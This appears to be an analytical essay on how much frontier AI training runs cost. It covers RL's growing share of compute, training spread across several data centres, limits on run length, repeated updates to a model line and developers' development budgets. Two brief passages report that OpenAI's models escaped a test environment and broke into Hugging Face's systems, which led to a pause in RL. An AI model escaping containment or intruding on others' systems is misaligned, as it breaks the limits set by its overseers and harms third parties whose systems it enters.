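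In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026) reported that the leading companies were "laser focused on scaling compute for RL" while they continued to refine pretraining. The clearest disclosure of 2026 came from Cursor, a smaller company that makes a programming tool and trains its own models for it. Cursor reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it had increased RL twentyfold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training had used more compute than pretraining the base model. Cursor explains that a later release, Composer 2.5, starts from Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot had published for anyone to use. For a model like that, one company pays for pretraining and another for RL, so no single company's accounts contain the full cost of the final training run.

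Cursor's case may not apply to frontier models. Cursor specialises in programming, so it can concentrate on tasks that are easy to check, and the base models it starts from are probably much smaller than Astra's. But its figures do show that RL can exceed pretraining in a commercial product, so it is unsafe to assume that an unpublished RL share is small.

### Whether more RL is worth buying

In October 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argued that scaling up RL gives poor returns. He cited two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They plotted the model's score on a mathematics competition against the amount of RL in training and against the amount of computing it used to answer. As Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) recounts the argument, using 100 times more computing to answer raised the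 score from around 20% to around 80%, while 100 times more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that matching the full rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL.

A small difference in the slope read from the charts changes the result by more than a factor of two, though the result is discouraging either way. Ord treated the RL line as half as steep as the other, which gives a factor of 10,000. A literal reading of 33 points per hundredfold increase gives about 4,300.

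Ord attributes the poor returns to RL mostly teaching a model to make good use of longer answers. The developer pays for the training once, but someone pays for the longer answers every time the model works on a problem. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives a further reason. On the hardest tasks, an attempt may run to a million tokens, yet the checker returns only success or failure, which is at most one bit of information. In pretraining, the model can learn from every token. The essay estimates that RL yields roughly a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining, and predicts that the gap will widen as tasks get longer.

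If RL is this inefficient, it has succeeded so far because developers had spent so little on it that they could scale it up many times with a much smaller increase in total cost. Cursor, for example, scaled up its post-training twentyfold. If this raised the cost of post-training from about a twentieth of the cost of pretraining to the same amount, the total cost roughly doubled. Another twentyfold increase would multiply the total by more than ten.

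Epoch AI agrees that when a model can solve a task at all, letting it work longer is often a better use of compute than more RL training, and that RL lets models do new tasks largely by making longer answers productive. It disagrees about how long the burden lasts and how poor the returns to RL are.

Epoch AI points out that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. That is about fivefold a year, the bottom of Epoch's range. Epoch acknowledges that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models made by distillation, which tend to be more brittle in other work.

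Epoch calls the evidence on the returns to RL thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, and each chart has only a few points. The returns also depend on the algorithm. In one study of smaller runs, performance improved more than twice as fast with added compute under a newer RL algorithm as under the widely used one that DeepSeek chose for R1. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL when it was a tiny part of the total cost, so the o1 and o3 results may be a poor guide to what a careful developer gets now.

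The dispute matters for forecasts because the two positions imply different patterns of spending. If Ord is right, another tenfold increase in RL will soon cost more than it is worth. Further gains will come from letting models work longer, which adds to the cost of serving them, not of training them. The cost of the largest run could then level off while capability and total spending kept rising. If Epoch is right, RL will stay worth its cost for longer, and billion-dollar and ten-billion-dollar runs will arrive sooner, with much of their cost in post-training.

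Ord's arithmetic is strong, but his data are weak. Once RL matches pretraining in size, each further increase costs many times more than the early ones did, whatever the exact slope. The figure of 10,000 is much less reliable because it depends on one company's unlabelled charts from RL's first year. Developers have kept buying more RL since then, so they evidently expected it to be worth the money, but this doesn't refute Ord because much of that growth still came from a small base. A better test would be for a developer to increase RL tenfold after it already equals pretraining and publish the results.

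### OpenAI's RL run of August 2026

OpenAI may be approaching that point. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced the pause on 18 August and said that its "largest planned frontier RL run remains on hold".

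This wording treats an RL phase as a separate run, with its own schedule and rank by size. RL used to be described as the last stage of making a particular model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, explains that the company had held back larger RL runs "for future versions of Astra", and that on 28 August it had restarted "the large frontier RL run that was previously paused". Astra itself came out on 3 September, so the large RL run was under way before the public had the first Astra model, and it was meant to produce a later version.

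OpenAI's two posts seem to differ on whether the run had begun. In August the run was planned and on hold, which suggests that it had not started, but in September OpenAI wrote of restarting it, which suggests that it had. Most likely both posts refer to one run that had started in some preliminary form. Either way, nothing OpenAI wrote about the run makes its starting date clear.

Pauses also distort estimates based on chip count and run length. An outsider who counted a two-week pause as training would add about $67 million to the estimate for 100,000 chips at $2 an hour. The company probably used the chips for other work during the pause. OpenAI has not released the chip count, duration or cost of this run.

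### What "the largest run" can still mean

"Largest training run" used to have one meaning in practice, because the run with the most pretraining also used the most FLOP and cost the most money. Once RL is also a large expense, the most pretraining, the most FLOP and the highest cost can belong to different models.

Suppose one developer uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP for pretraining and almost none for RL, while a second uses 3 × 10^26 for pretraining and 1 × 10^26 for RL. On H800s at $2 an hour, with a utilisation of 0.25 for pretraining and 0.10 for RL, the first run costs about $1.1 billion and the second about $1.2 billion, even though the second uses a fifth fewer FLOP. At an RL utilisation of 0.05, the second run would cost about $1.8 billion.

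The largest pretraining run is still a meaningful record, but it is no longer a good guide to which model cost the most. Pretraining occupies a large block of chips for a few months and produces an identifiable base model, and its size gives some indication of which companies can assemble that much hardware.

The record for the largest RL run is also meaningful, since OpenAI evidently plans and schedules such runs separately. But the cost of an RL run excludes the cost of training the base model, and the run may update an existing model rather than produce a new one. The first billion-dollar RL run would therefore be a different event from the one people were forecasting in 2023.

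The cost of the largest final training run, counting both phases, comes closest to what those forecasters meant, but it is also the hardest measure to estimate from outside. An analyst needs to know the RL share and the utilisation during RL, and the leading companies publish neither. For a run on the scale of Grok 4, a wrong guess about either can shift the estimate by hundreds of millions of dollars. Ranking runs by FLOP avoids prices but undercounts RL, so it becomes more misleading as companies spend more on RL.

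The companies themselves announce chip counts. OpenAI's figure for Astra, more than 100,000 GPUs, doesn't show how many operations those GPUs performed. At the typical utilisations in Denain and Wu's ranges, the same chips running for the same number of days would complete less than half as many operations in RL as in pretraining, for the same rent.

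## Training across several data centres and after release

An outsider can use a chip count to estimate a run's cost only if they know which chips the run used and when it stopped. Developers now train some models at several data centres at once, and they keep training many models after releasing them. When the sites update one set of weights in step, the training is still one run, but an outsider can't judge its size from a single site. Training after release is a bigger problem for the billion-dollar milestone, because a developer can spend more than a billion dollars on one line of models without any single run costing that much.

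### Keeping several sites in step

At every pretraining step, the chips use a large batch of text to compute a gradient, which is a set of small corrections to the model's weights. A developer can train at several sites using data parallelism, which puts a copy of the model at each site and gives each copy a share of every batch. The sites exchange and combine their gradients, then apply the same result, so all the copies stay identical. Mark Russinovich of Microsoft's cloud division said in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that one slow part of the process holds up the whole job while the other chips sit idle.

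The speed of the links between sites depends on the size of the model and the time between steps:

> bandwidth = number of weights × bits per correction ÷ time for the exchange

Suppose a model has 2 trillion weights and each correction takes up 2 bytes. At every step, neighbouring sites exchange about 4 terabytes, or 32 terabits. If a step takes 30 seconds and the exchange runs in the background throughout, the link has to carry about 1 terabit per second. A 100-day run would have 288,000 such steps, fairly close to the roughly 235,000 that Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates for DeepSeek V3.

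In practice, some of the exchange has to wait until the computation ends. In its study of a decentralised run, Epoch AI limits the exchange to 5% of the computing time, which would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. For the model with 2 trillion weights, the exchange must then finish in 1.5 seconds, which requires about 21 terabits per second. One pair of optical fibres can carry this, since standard equipment sends 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second down each pair. Over an ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second, the exchange would take almost an hour at every step.

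Epoch AI's own, much harder example is a model with 72 trillion weights, trained at 23 sites near gas power plants in the eastern United States. The sites would draw 10 gigawatts in total and be linked by a 4,800-kilometre fibre network. Epoch estimates that making batches larger than 1.1 billion tokens would hardly improve the corrections to the weights in this run. The run therefore needs about 1.8 million steps, or one every 4.8 seconds to finish in 100 days. Exchanging the gradients in under a quarter of a second would take 6,000 terabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable across the Atlantic.

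Epoch AI estimates that the network linking the sites would cost about $410 million. The data centres would cost about $90 billion to build, and the racks of chips about $150 billion more. A signal covers the 4,800 kilometres in 24 milliseconds, so distance is not an obstacle. Spreading a run over many sites would add less than 0.2% to the cost of the buildings and chips, so a cost estimate can ignore the links between sites if it counts every chip.

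Moving data also limits a run at a single site. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI and David Schneider-Joseph estimated that a three-month run could not efficiently exceed about 2 × 10^28 FLOP with the technology of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. Past that size, the chips would spend more time moving data than computing. The 10-gigawatt run would be two and a half times as large, but for that run Epoch assumed that engineers had already solved how to coordinate the chips within each site.

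The limit is close to the $10 billion milestone. Under the assumptions used earlier for GPT-6 Astra, 100,000 chips perform roughly 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, for $0.5 billion to $1 billion. At the same price per FLOP, a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would cost about $7 billion to $14 billion. A developer spending $10 billion on one short pretraining run might therefore get poor value from the last few billion. Better chips and networks would raise the limit, and a longer run would avoid it.

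### The runs that have used several sites

Google has trained models across several data centres since at least 2023. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google trained Gemini Ultra this way, and that its network was fast enough for ordinary synchronised training. Google did the same for the next generations. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes splitting each batch over several pods, groups of 8,960 of Google's own chips, in more than one data centre.

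Epoch AI estimates that training Gemini 2.5 took between 2 and 20 pods, and suspects they were in two to four neighbouring data centre buildings, perhaps on one campus in New Albany. If so, an outsider who found the campus could still have counted the chips, but would have had to include every building.

Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the company had to use several clusters for GPT-4.5 because the model needed more compute than any one cluster had available. A single site can hold more than one cluster, so his remark doesn't show how far apart the machines were.

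Microsoft has linked sites over a greater distance. In late 2025 it connected a new data centre in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Light takes about six milliseconds to travel that far in optical fibre. Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft manager, described the result as "a network of sites supporting that one job". But neither of the company's two announcements names a model that Microsoft or OpenAI trained across both sites. Russinovich also said that nobody had yet run into the problem of training across regions, because nobody had reached the necessary scale. The announcements are good evidence that Microsoft expects runs to outgrow a single site, but they are weak evidence that any run had already done so.

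Nvidia has tested the idea at a similar distance. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights at two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. But the largest run that OpenAI has described, GPT-6 Astra, took place at its site in Texas. A hundred thousand of its GPUs would need roughly 0.3 gigawatts by Epoch's figures, well within the capacity of the biggest campuses.

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large campuses as long as they can get the power. A single site has fewer links that can fail, needs permits from fewer authorities, and lets the developer adopt a training method that requires more communication. Power companies make large sites harder to build. Connecting a new load of more than 200 megawatts to the grid takes over 55 months, and utilities worry that a customer such as OpenAI could go bankrupt after they have built the lines. Epoch guesses that developers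 will build sites of up to about a gigawatt and spread their clusters over several locations once they need more than 10 gigawatts.

Linked sites make a training run's cost harder to estimate from outside, and the estimate could be too high or too low. Suppose a developer has two linked sites with 100,000 chips each and trains a model for 100 days. At $2 per GPU-hour, an analyst who counts one site gets $0.48 billion, and one who counts both gets $0.96 billion. Both figures may be wrong. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the company's network moves pretraining, RL, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation between sites to keep the chips busy. The number of chips working on one model could therefore change from week to week, and satellite pictures of the buildings would not show this.

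### Synchronising less often

Developers can also cut the traffic between sites by exchanging results less often. In a method called DiLoCo, which Google researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model on its own text for a number of steps. Then the sites compare how far their copies have moved:

> change at each site = weights at the last exchange − weights now

The software averages these changes over all the sites and treats the average as a gradient to update the weights from the last exchange. It then sends the updated weights to every site, and the sites go back to training separately.

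If the sites exchange results once every 500 steps, total traffic falls by a factor of 500. For the model with 2 trillion weights and 30-second steps, average traffic drops from 1 terabit per second to about 2 gigabits per second, which a business internet connection can carry. The basic method still sends everything in one burst, so a later version sends the weights in pieces at staggered times.

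When copies of a model train at separate sites, they diverge between exchanges of updates, so the model learns less from the same computation. Epoch AI cites a study in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that holds at a larger scale, matching the result of a $700 million run at one site would cost about $1.05 billion across eight. The developer would then pass the billion-dollar milestone because its training was less efficient. It could save some chip time, however, because separate sites cope better with breakdowns.

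Google's newest version of the method is designed to make this saving. In ordinary synchronised training, one broken chip can stop all the others. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 150,000 chips has about 17 failures an hour. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a system in which a central program collects updates from the sites that are ready and skips those that have stalled. The team simulated clusters of different sizes and measured the share of time the chips spent on useful work.

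| Simulated chips | One synchronised group | 16 separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 99% |
| 300,000 | 80% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 69% | 96% |
| 2.4 million | 40% | 86% |

Based on these shares, work that costs $1 billion on 300,000 chips split into 16 groups would cost about $1.2 billion if the chips ran as one group. The figures come from a simulation with an assumed failure rate, and the team's real experiments used only thousands of chips.

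The real experiments produced good models. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a comparison using Gemma 4 models, those trained with the new method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% with ordinary training. The loss that Epoch AI describes could still be present, because a benchmark average may hardly change when training is somewhat less effective. The 12-billion-weight model was also more than a hundred times smaller than one with 2 trillion weights, so nobody outside Google can yet tell whether the method works for a frontier model.

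Google also mixed two generations of its chips in one run and got the same quality as with a single type. Mixing chips makes a run harder to price, because the usual formulas multiply chip-hours by one hourly price. A developer that adds older, cheaper chips may raise its chip count substantially but its cost very little.

Low-traffic methods have also encouraged people to train models over the public internet on machals belonging to many owners. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from one large company training across its own dispersed clusters. The distinction matters for forecasts because the internet projects are much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that their largest pretraining runs use about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4. Their scale has grown about 20-fold a year, but at that rate they would still need more than five years to catch up with the frontier,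 so none of them is likely to be the first ten-billion-dollar run.

### Generating RL attempts elsewhere

RL is easier to spread across data centres than pretraining. The machines that generate the attempts need only a recent copy of the model, send back mostly text, and don't have to exchange gradients with each other.

In asynchronous RL, the machines that write attempts do not wait for the latest weights. They keep writing with a version that is typically two to five updates old. Prime Intellect, a start-up that trains models on dispersed computers, used this method for its INTELLECT-2 model in 2025. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines took part. The software threw away groups of attempts that the model could learn nothing from, so the machines writing attempts used four times as much compute as the training machines. An outsider who priced only the training machines would have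 missed about four-fifths of the compute.

Most of the traffic comes from sending out the weights. RL changes each weight so slightly that, at the usual 16-bit precision, many of the stored numbers stay exactly the same, so the trainer doesn't need to send them. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that this cut the data sent by more than a hundredfold in a live test over the public internet, without harming the training.

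Delay is a problem for some kinds of post-training, including distillation, that need attempts from the current version of the model (*Train High, Ship Low*, 2026). But commercial developers do spread RL over long distances. Cursor's *Composer 2 technical report* describes an RL pipeline that spans several regions. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) mentions a system called ROSE that borrows chips used to serve customers and moves the weights between clusters.

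Chips shared with other work make it harder to decide what counts as part of a training run than distant chips do. If a chip in another state works on attempts for three months, its rent is clearly part of the run's cost. If a chip serves customers by day and generates attempts at night, it is part of the run for only some of each day, and only the developer's records can show which part. A reasonable rule would be to count all chip time spent producing or processing data that changes the weights, wherever the chip is, but outsiders don't have the records to apply it.

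### How long a run can last

Training runs have been getting longer as well as larger. Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5) across 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest at the time by training compute. Elsewhere, Epoch gives the growth as 1.2-fold a year. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

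Epoch AI expects this to stop, because a very long run is a bad bargain. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer that starts early gets more computing time but commits itself to older technology. The best length can be found with a short calculation. Let T be the length of the run in years and g the yearly rate at which chips and methods improve. For a model that has to be ready by a fixed date:

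> useful compute is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g

The factor T represents the extra computing time, and e^(−gT) represents what the developer loses by using technology that is T years older. Epoch AI estimates that better methods make training 3 times as efficient each year and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much hardware performance. Together these give a factor of about 4 a year, so g is 1.4 and the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch's median estimate. Its 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because the pace of improvement in methods is uncertain.

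At the current trend, the largest runs would reach this limit in May 2027, though Epoch's interval for the date runs from August 2025 to September 2029. The trend implies a run of about seven months for a model released in September 2026, which is close to the longer of the durations assumed earlier for Astra. Those durations gave costs of $0.96 billion to $1.92 billion. Actual runs have often been shorter. Epoch reports that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3 and Grok-3 took about 100 days each.

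The limit is economic, and a developer could exceed it if it had a reason to. The limit also assumes that the developer fixes its technology on the first day. Epoch AI thinks developers can add newly bought chips during a run with some engineering effort, so it left the growth of training budgets out of the calculation. An outsider who multiplies the final chip count by the full length of such a run will overstate the cost. If a developer starts with 50,000 chips and doubles them halfway through, the run costs a quarter less than one that uses 100,000 chips throughout.

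If the 8.6-month limit holds, one chip can work for about 6,300 hours during a training run. At $2 to $4 per chip-hour, a developer would need between 400,000 and 800,000 chips to spend $10 billion. That many chips of the kind OpenAI used for Astra would draw about 1.1 to 2.2 gigawatts, and the largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. The first ten-billion-dollar run would therefore need either all of a site at least that large or several sites working together.

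A cap on the length of training runs could also slow the growth in their cost. In Epoch AI's trend, the cost of the most expensive runs rises 2.4-fold a year. While runs get 1.4 times longer each year, hourly spending needs to rise only 1.7-fold a year to sustain that trend. If run length stopped growing, developers would have to raise hourly spending 2.4-fold a year. Otherwise, costs would reach the milestones later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

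### Several releases from one base model

A developer can avoid the limit by training the same weights again later, with better methods and newer chips, and selling each improved version as a new release. It can continue pretraining on more text, often from one field, or run more RL. Many updates do both.

According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor chose the base for its coding model by comparing several published models on its own tests. It picked Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them at a time. Cursor continued pretraining that model on data that was mostly code. It used most of the compute in this stage on passages of up to 32,000 tokens, then ran a shorter phase on much longer passages and a brief one on selected coding tasks. It started RL after this stage.

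Cursor also tested whether the extra pretraining improved results after RL. It gave three copies of a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, different amounts of continued pretraining, then put each through an identical RL run. The copies that had become better at predicting code also scored better after RL. Three copies of one small model are not much evidence, but the result suggests that the costs of pretraining and RL are hard to separate. Some of the benefit of spending on pretraining appears only after RL, so a forecaster who counts either stage alone will misjudge what the money bought.

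Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026 and later released Composer 2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 also starts from Kimi K2.5. One pretraining run at Moonshot is therefore the basis for at least two Cursor products, besides Moonshot's own. Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a third company, Fireworks AI, which has a platform for RL and for running models (statement reproduced in Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026).

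The leading companies also reuse their own base models, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, though they reveal less about it. Outsiders can't tell from a new version number whether the company pretrained a new model, continued pretraining an old one or only ran more RL. Pretraining a new model might cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and running more RL a small fraction of that.

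### How a line of models can pass a billion dollars

Suppose a developer spends $600 million on a base run, including pretraining and the first round of post-training, and releases the resulting model. It then makes three updates, each continuing from the previous version and costing $150 million.

| Release | Cost of the new training | Total spent on the line |
|---|---|---|
| First model | $600 million | $600 million |
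| First update | $150 million | $750 million |
| Second update | $150 million | $900 million |
| Third update | $150 million | $1,050 million |

No run in the table costs close to a billion dollars, and neither would further updates of the same size. Total spending on the model line passes a billion dollars with the third update. If the developer releases an update every four months, this happens a year after the first model's release, with no event that a newspaper or forecasting site would notice. A forecaster watching for the first billion-dollar run would not have seen one, even though the newest model had taken more than a billion dollars in total to make.

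The third update cost $150 million if the run includes only the new work, or $1.05 billion if it includes everything needed to make the model from nothing. The larger figure is closer to what people meant in 2023 when they talked about a billion-dollar model, but adding such figures across several models counts the earlier work more than once. The full costs of the four releases are $600 million, $750 million, $900 million and $1.05 billion, which total $3.3 billion, although the developer spent only $1.05 billion.

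A model's total cost also depends on which earlier model it was trained from. In the table, each update builds on the last. If the developer had instead trained three separate updates from the first model, each would have cost $750 million, counting the first model's training. No model would have passed a billion dollars, although the developer would still have spent $1.05 billion. Cumulative compute, which some lawmakers count, also includes only the training of a model and the earlier models it was built from. To work out the total for Composer 2.5, for example, an outsider would need to know whether it continued from Composer 2 or started again from Kimi K2.5.

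The example also depends on the updates staying small. If each update cost three times as much as the one before, they would cost $150 million, $450 million and $1.35 billion. The third would pass the milestone on its own, and the record would then belong to a run that started from a finished model. Cursor's twentyfold increase in RL on one pretrained model shows that updates can grow quickly, at least from a low base. OpenAI's large RL run for later versions of Astra may be an update that costs as much as a base run, but the company has not published its cost.

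### Models that keep learning in use

Strictly, continual learning means that a model keeps adjusting its weights while people use it. Releasing updates is different, because the training for an update such as Composer 2.5 has a beginning and an end, even if outsiders do not know the dates.

Cursor has also come closer to the strict sense. In March 2026, just after releasing Composer 2, it described "real-time RL", in which it trains Composer on signals from customers' real sessions and ships an updated version as often as every few hours.

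Engineers have built some of the machinery that strict continual learning would need. The machines writing attempts for Composer 2 could load new weights partway through an answer. ROSE runs RL on chips that serve customers, and researchers who sent weight updates over the public internet showed that distant machines can stay current at low cost. But each Cursor update is still a finished set of weights, and OpenAI has also described plans for a series of Astra versions. None of these cases is an example of a model that changes its weights continuously while serving customers, although Cursor has cut the interval between versions to hours.

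Testing is one reason to be cautious about predicting when that will change. Developers test a model before releasing it, but updates every few hours leave little time for long tests, and a model that changed continuously would never be finished enough to test in the usual way. OpenAI paused RL for two weeks in 2026 after its models broke into another company's systems, and such a pause would be harder if training were part of serving customers.

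If a company did run a model like this, the training run would have no natural end point at which to total its cost. A developer that spent $2 million a day on updates would pass $1 billion after 500 days, but that total would reflect only how long the updates had continued. Much of the spending would also cover both serving customers and training, because the model would learn from the answers it gave. An accountant would have to decide how much of the cost of each answer to count as training. Annual spending would still be a clear figure, and Amodei was already using that unit in early 2026.

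## Spending on experiments, unreleased models and model families

Even the total cost of every run in a model family leaves out most of what the developer spent to make those models. Development compute is all the computation a company buys to make models rather than to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that less than a tenth of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on development compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of the models it released.

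### What the rest of the money buys

Much of the rest goes to experiments. A change that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, so researchers train the same design at several sizes to check that the gain holds. They also do trial runs, called derisking runs, before an expensive run. Many experiments fail, but they still add to the company's chip costs.

Some of the money pays for large models that never become products. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth with more than three times the compute of GPT-4, but Epoch AI notes that it did not clearly beat rival companies' best models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions reports that Meta discussed abandoning it.

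Developers also use models to write training material, called synthetic data, for other models. Training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher, is known as distillation. The developer has to train the teacher and then run it to generate the data.

Most companies also sell several sizes of a model at once. Each size needs its own final run, paid for from the same budget as the flagship's. OpenAI sold GPT-4o alongside GPT-4o mini, which Epoch AI thinks took between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP to train, compared with 1 to 5 × 10^25 for the full version. A smaller model is not always much worse. According to Epoch AI, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini in only about 56% of head-to-head comparisons, although the mini models do worse on tasks that need a lot of recalled knowledge.

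### How Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's share

OpenAI has not published a breakdown of its compute, so Epoch AI relied on press reports about documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. OpenAI was reportedly spending $3 billion on compute for training and $1.8 billion on compute for serving customers. It also reportedly recorded a $1 billion charge for research compute that it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, so it counted the charge as $2 billion of spending. It then combined training and research because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them.

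The result depends on the two-year assumption. If OpenAI spread the cost over four years, the total would be $7 billion and the share of final runs about 7%. If it did not spread the cost, the total would be $4 billion and the share about 12%. The investor documents also relied on projections for the last three months of the year. Epoch found the totals consistent with OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and its reported heavy losses.

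Epoch AI estimated the cost of each released model's final training run, and the total came to about $480 million. GPT-4.5, the large run at Goodyear, Arizona, accounts for about $390 million of this, using the middle of Epoch's range for each input (about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per chip-hour). That leaves about $90 million for every other model OpenAI released in the period, including GPT-4o, the o-series reasoning models and the video model Sora Turbo. Epoch's compute estimate for Sora Turbo alone spans a factor of a hundred, from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP.

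The 9.6% share covers all the released models together, so the largest run's share was smaller. On these figures, GPT-4.5 took about 8% of OpenAI's development compute for the year.

A company pays to train a model months before releasing it. Epoch AI therefore compared OpenAI's spending in 2024 with the cost of training the models it released from April 2024 to March 2025. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024 but did not release it until early 2025. If Epoch had counted only the models released in 2024, it would have left out the most expensive run of the year, and the released models' share of the spending would have been about 2%.

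### The two Chinese companies

A result from one company in one year could be an exception. Denain and Wu repeated the analysis for MiniMax and Z.ai, using the spending on development compute that both companies had to disclose when they went public. They used the same three-month lag between spending and release, and counted a base model's cost only once when the company had also released a fine-tuned version.

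| Company | Spending period | Models counted | Development compute | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | April 2024 to March 2025 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Final runs were a minority of the spending at all three companies, even though OpenAI's budget was more than twenty times larger than either of the others. The exact shares are much less certain. In each round of their simulation, Denain and Wu drew one utilisation rate and one chip price for all of a company's models, because they thought these depended on the market, not the model. If the estimated price is too high for one model, it is too high for all of them, so the errors do not cancel out.

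MiniMax's figure depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model. Denain and Wu had little information about its training and estimated that it cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They considered this reasonable because the Hailuo models brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training the products that earn the most. With the other models held at their median cost, final runs would account for about 16% of the budget at the low end of the Hailuo range and about 48% at the high end.

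Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu treat this as a lower bound because they removed the cost of Hailuo's final run but not of the experiments behind it. If those experiments also took about a third of the budget, the share for MiniMax's remaining models would be about 18%.

The spending totals have problems too. In a separate Epoch AI breakdown of company expenses, MiniMax spent $142 million on development compute in the first nine months of 2025. Denain and Wu give slightly less for a full year that includes those nine months, so one of the two periods is probably wrong. If the breakdown is right, MiniMax spent more over the full year than they report, and its final runs made up less than 22.6% of the total. Z.ai's total covers only what it paid outside companies for computing, not the cost of hardware it owns, so the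 share of its final runs may also be lower than the reported 12.3%.

Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. Such a company can skip many experiments by reading the leaders' papers, training on their models' outputs or simply learning that something is possible. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

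All three shares measure spending. Chips do less work per hour in experiments than in a final run, because they stand idle while researchers fix faults or decide what to try next. Suppose a company spends 10% of its money on final runs at a utilisation of 0.30 and the other 90% on experiments at 0.15. The final runs then account for about 18% of the FLOP. A forecaster who used the share of spending to estimate the share of computation that went into released models would therefore underestimate it.

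### Budgets in 2025 and 2026

No developer has published a breakdown that allows the same calculation for a later year, but several totals are available. OpenAI spent a reported $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between development and serving customers. That suggests about $8 billion for development, close to the $9 billion in the projections reported earlier. If GPT-5's smaller final run also cost less than GPT-4.5's, the flagship's share of the budget fell from about 8% to less than 5%.

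OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If it again uses half of that for development, and the largest run takes 8% of development spending as it did in 2024, that run would cost about $2 billion. The rental estimates for GPT-6 Astra, $0.48 billion to $1.92 billion, would be 2% to 8% of a $25 billion development budget. OpenAI may well have changed the share it spends on development, since revenue and usage have grown quickly.

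Using press reports, Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on training and about $2.7 billion on serving customers, or $6.8 billion together. Anthropic's prospectus later gave a figure of $7.3 billion for all computing capacity that year, according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The total from the press reports was therefore about 7% too low, which is close by the standards of this subject.

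Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), gives no separate figure for training, so Tom's Hardware estimated it for the first half of 2026 by subtracting $2.38 billion for serving customers and at most $0.64 billion for free access to Claude from the $8.95 billion total. That left at least $5.93 billion, which includes the company's own use of Claude and is about five times the figure for the first half of 2025.

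Adding what Anthropic spent in the second half of 2025 brings the total to very roughly $8.8 billion for the twelve months to June 2026. Anthropic's largest run cost about $0.7 billion if it took the same share of the budget as GPT-4.5 did at OpenAI, and about $1.1 billion if it took the 13% that Hailuo 02 did at MiniMax. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from Anthropic's budget whether it has trained a billion-dollar model, even though they now know that budget better than any other frontier developer's.

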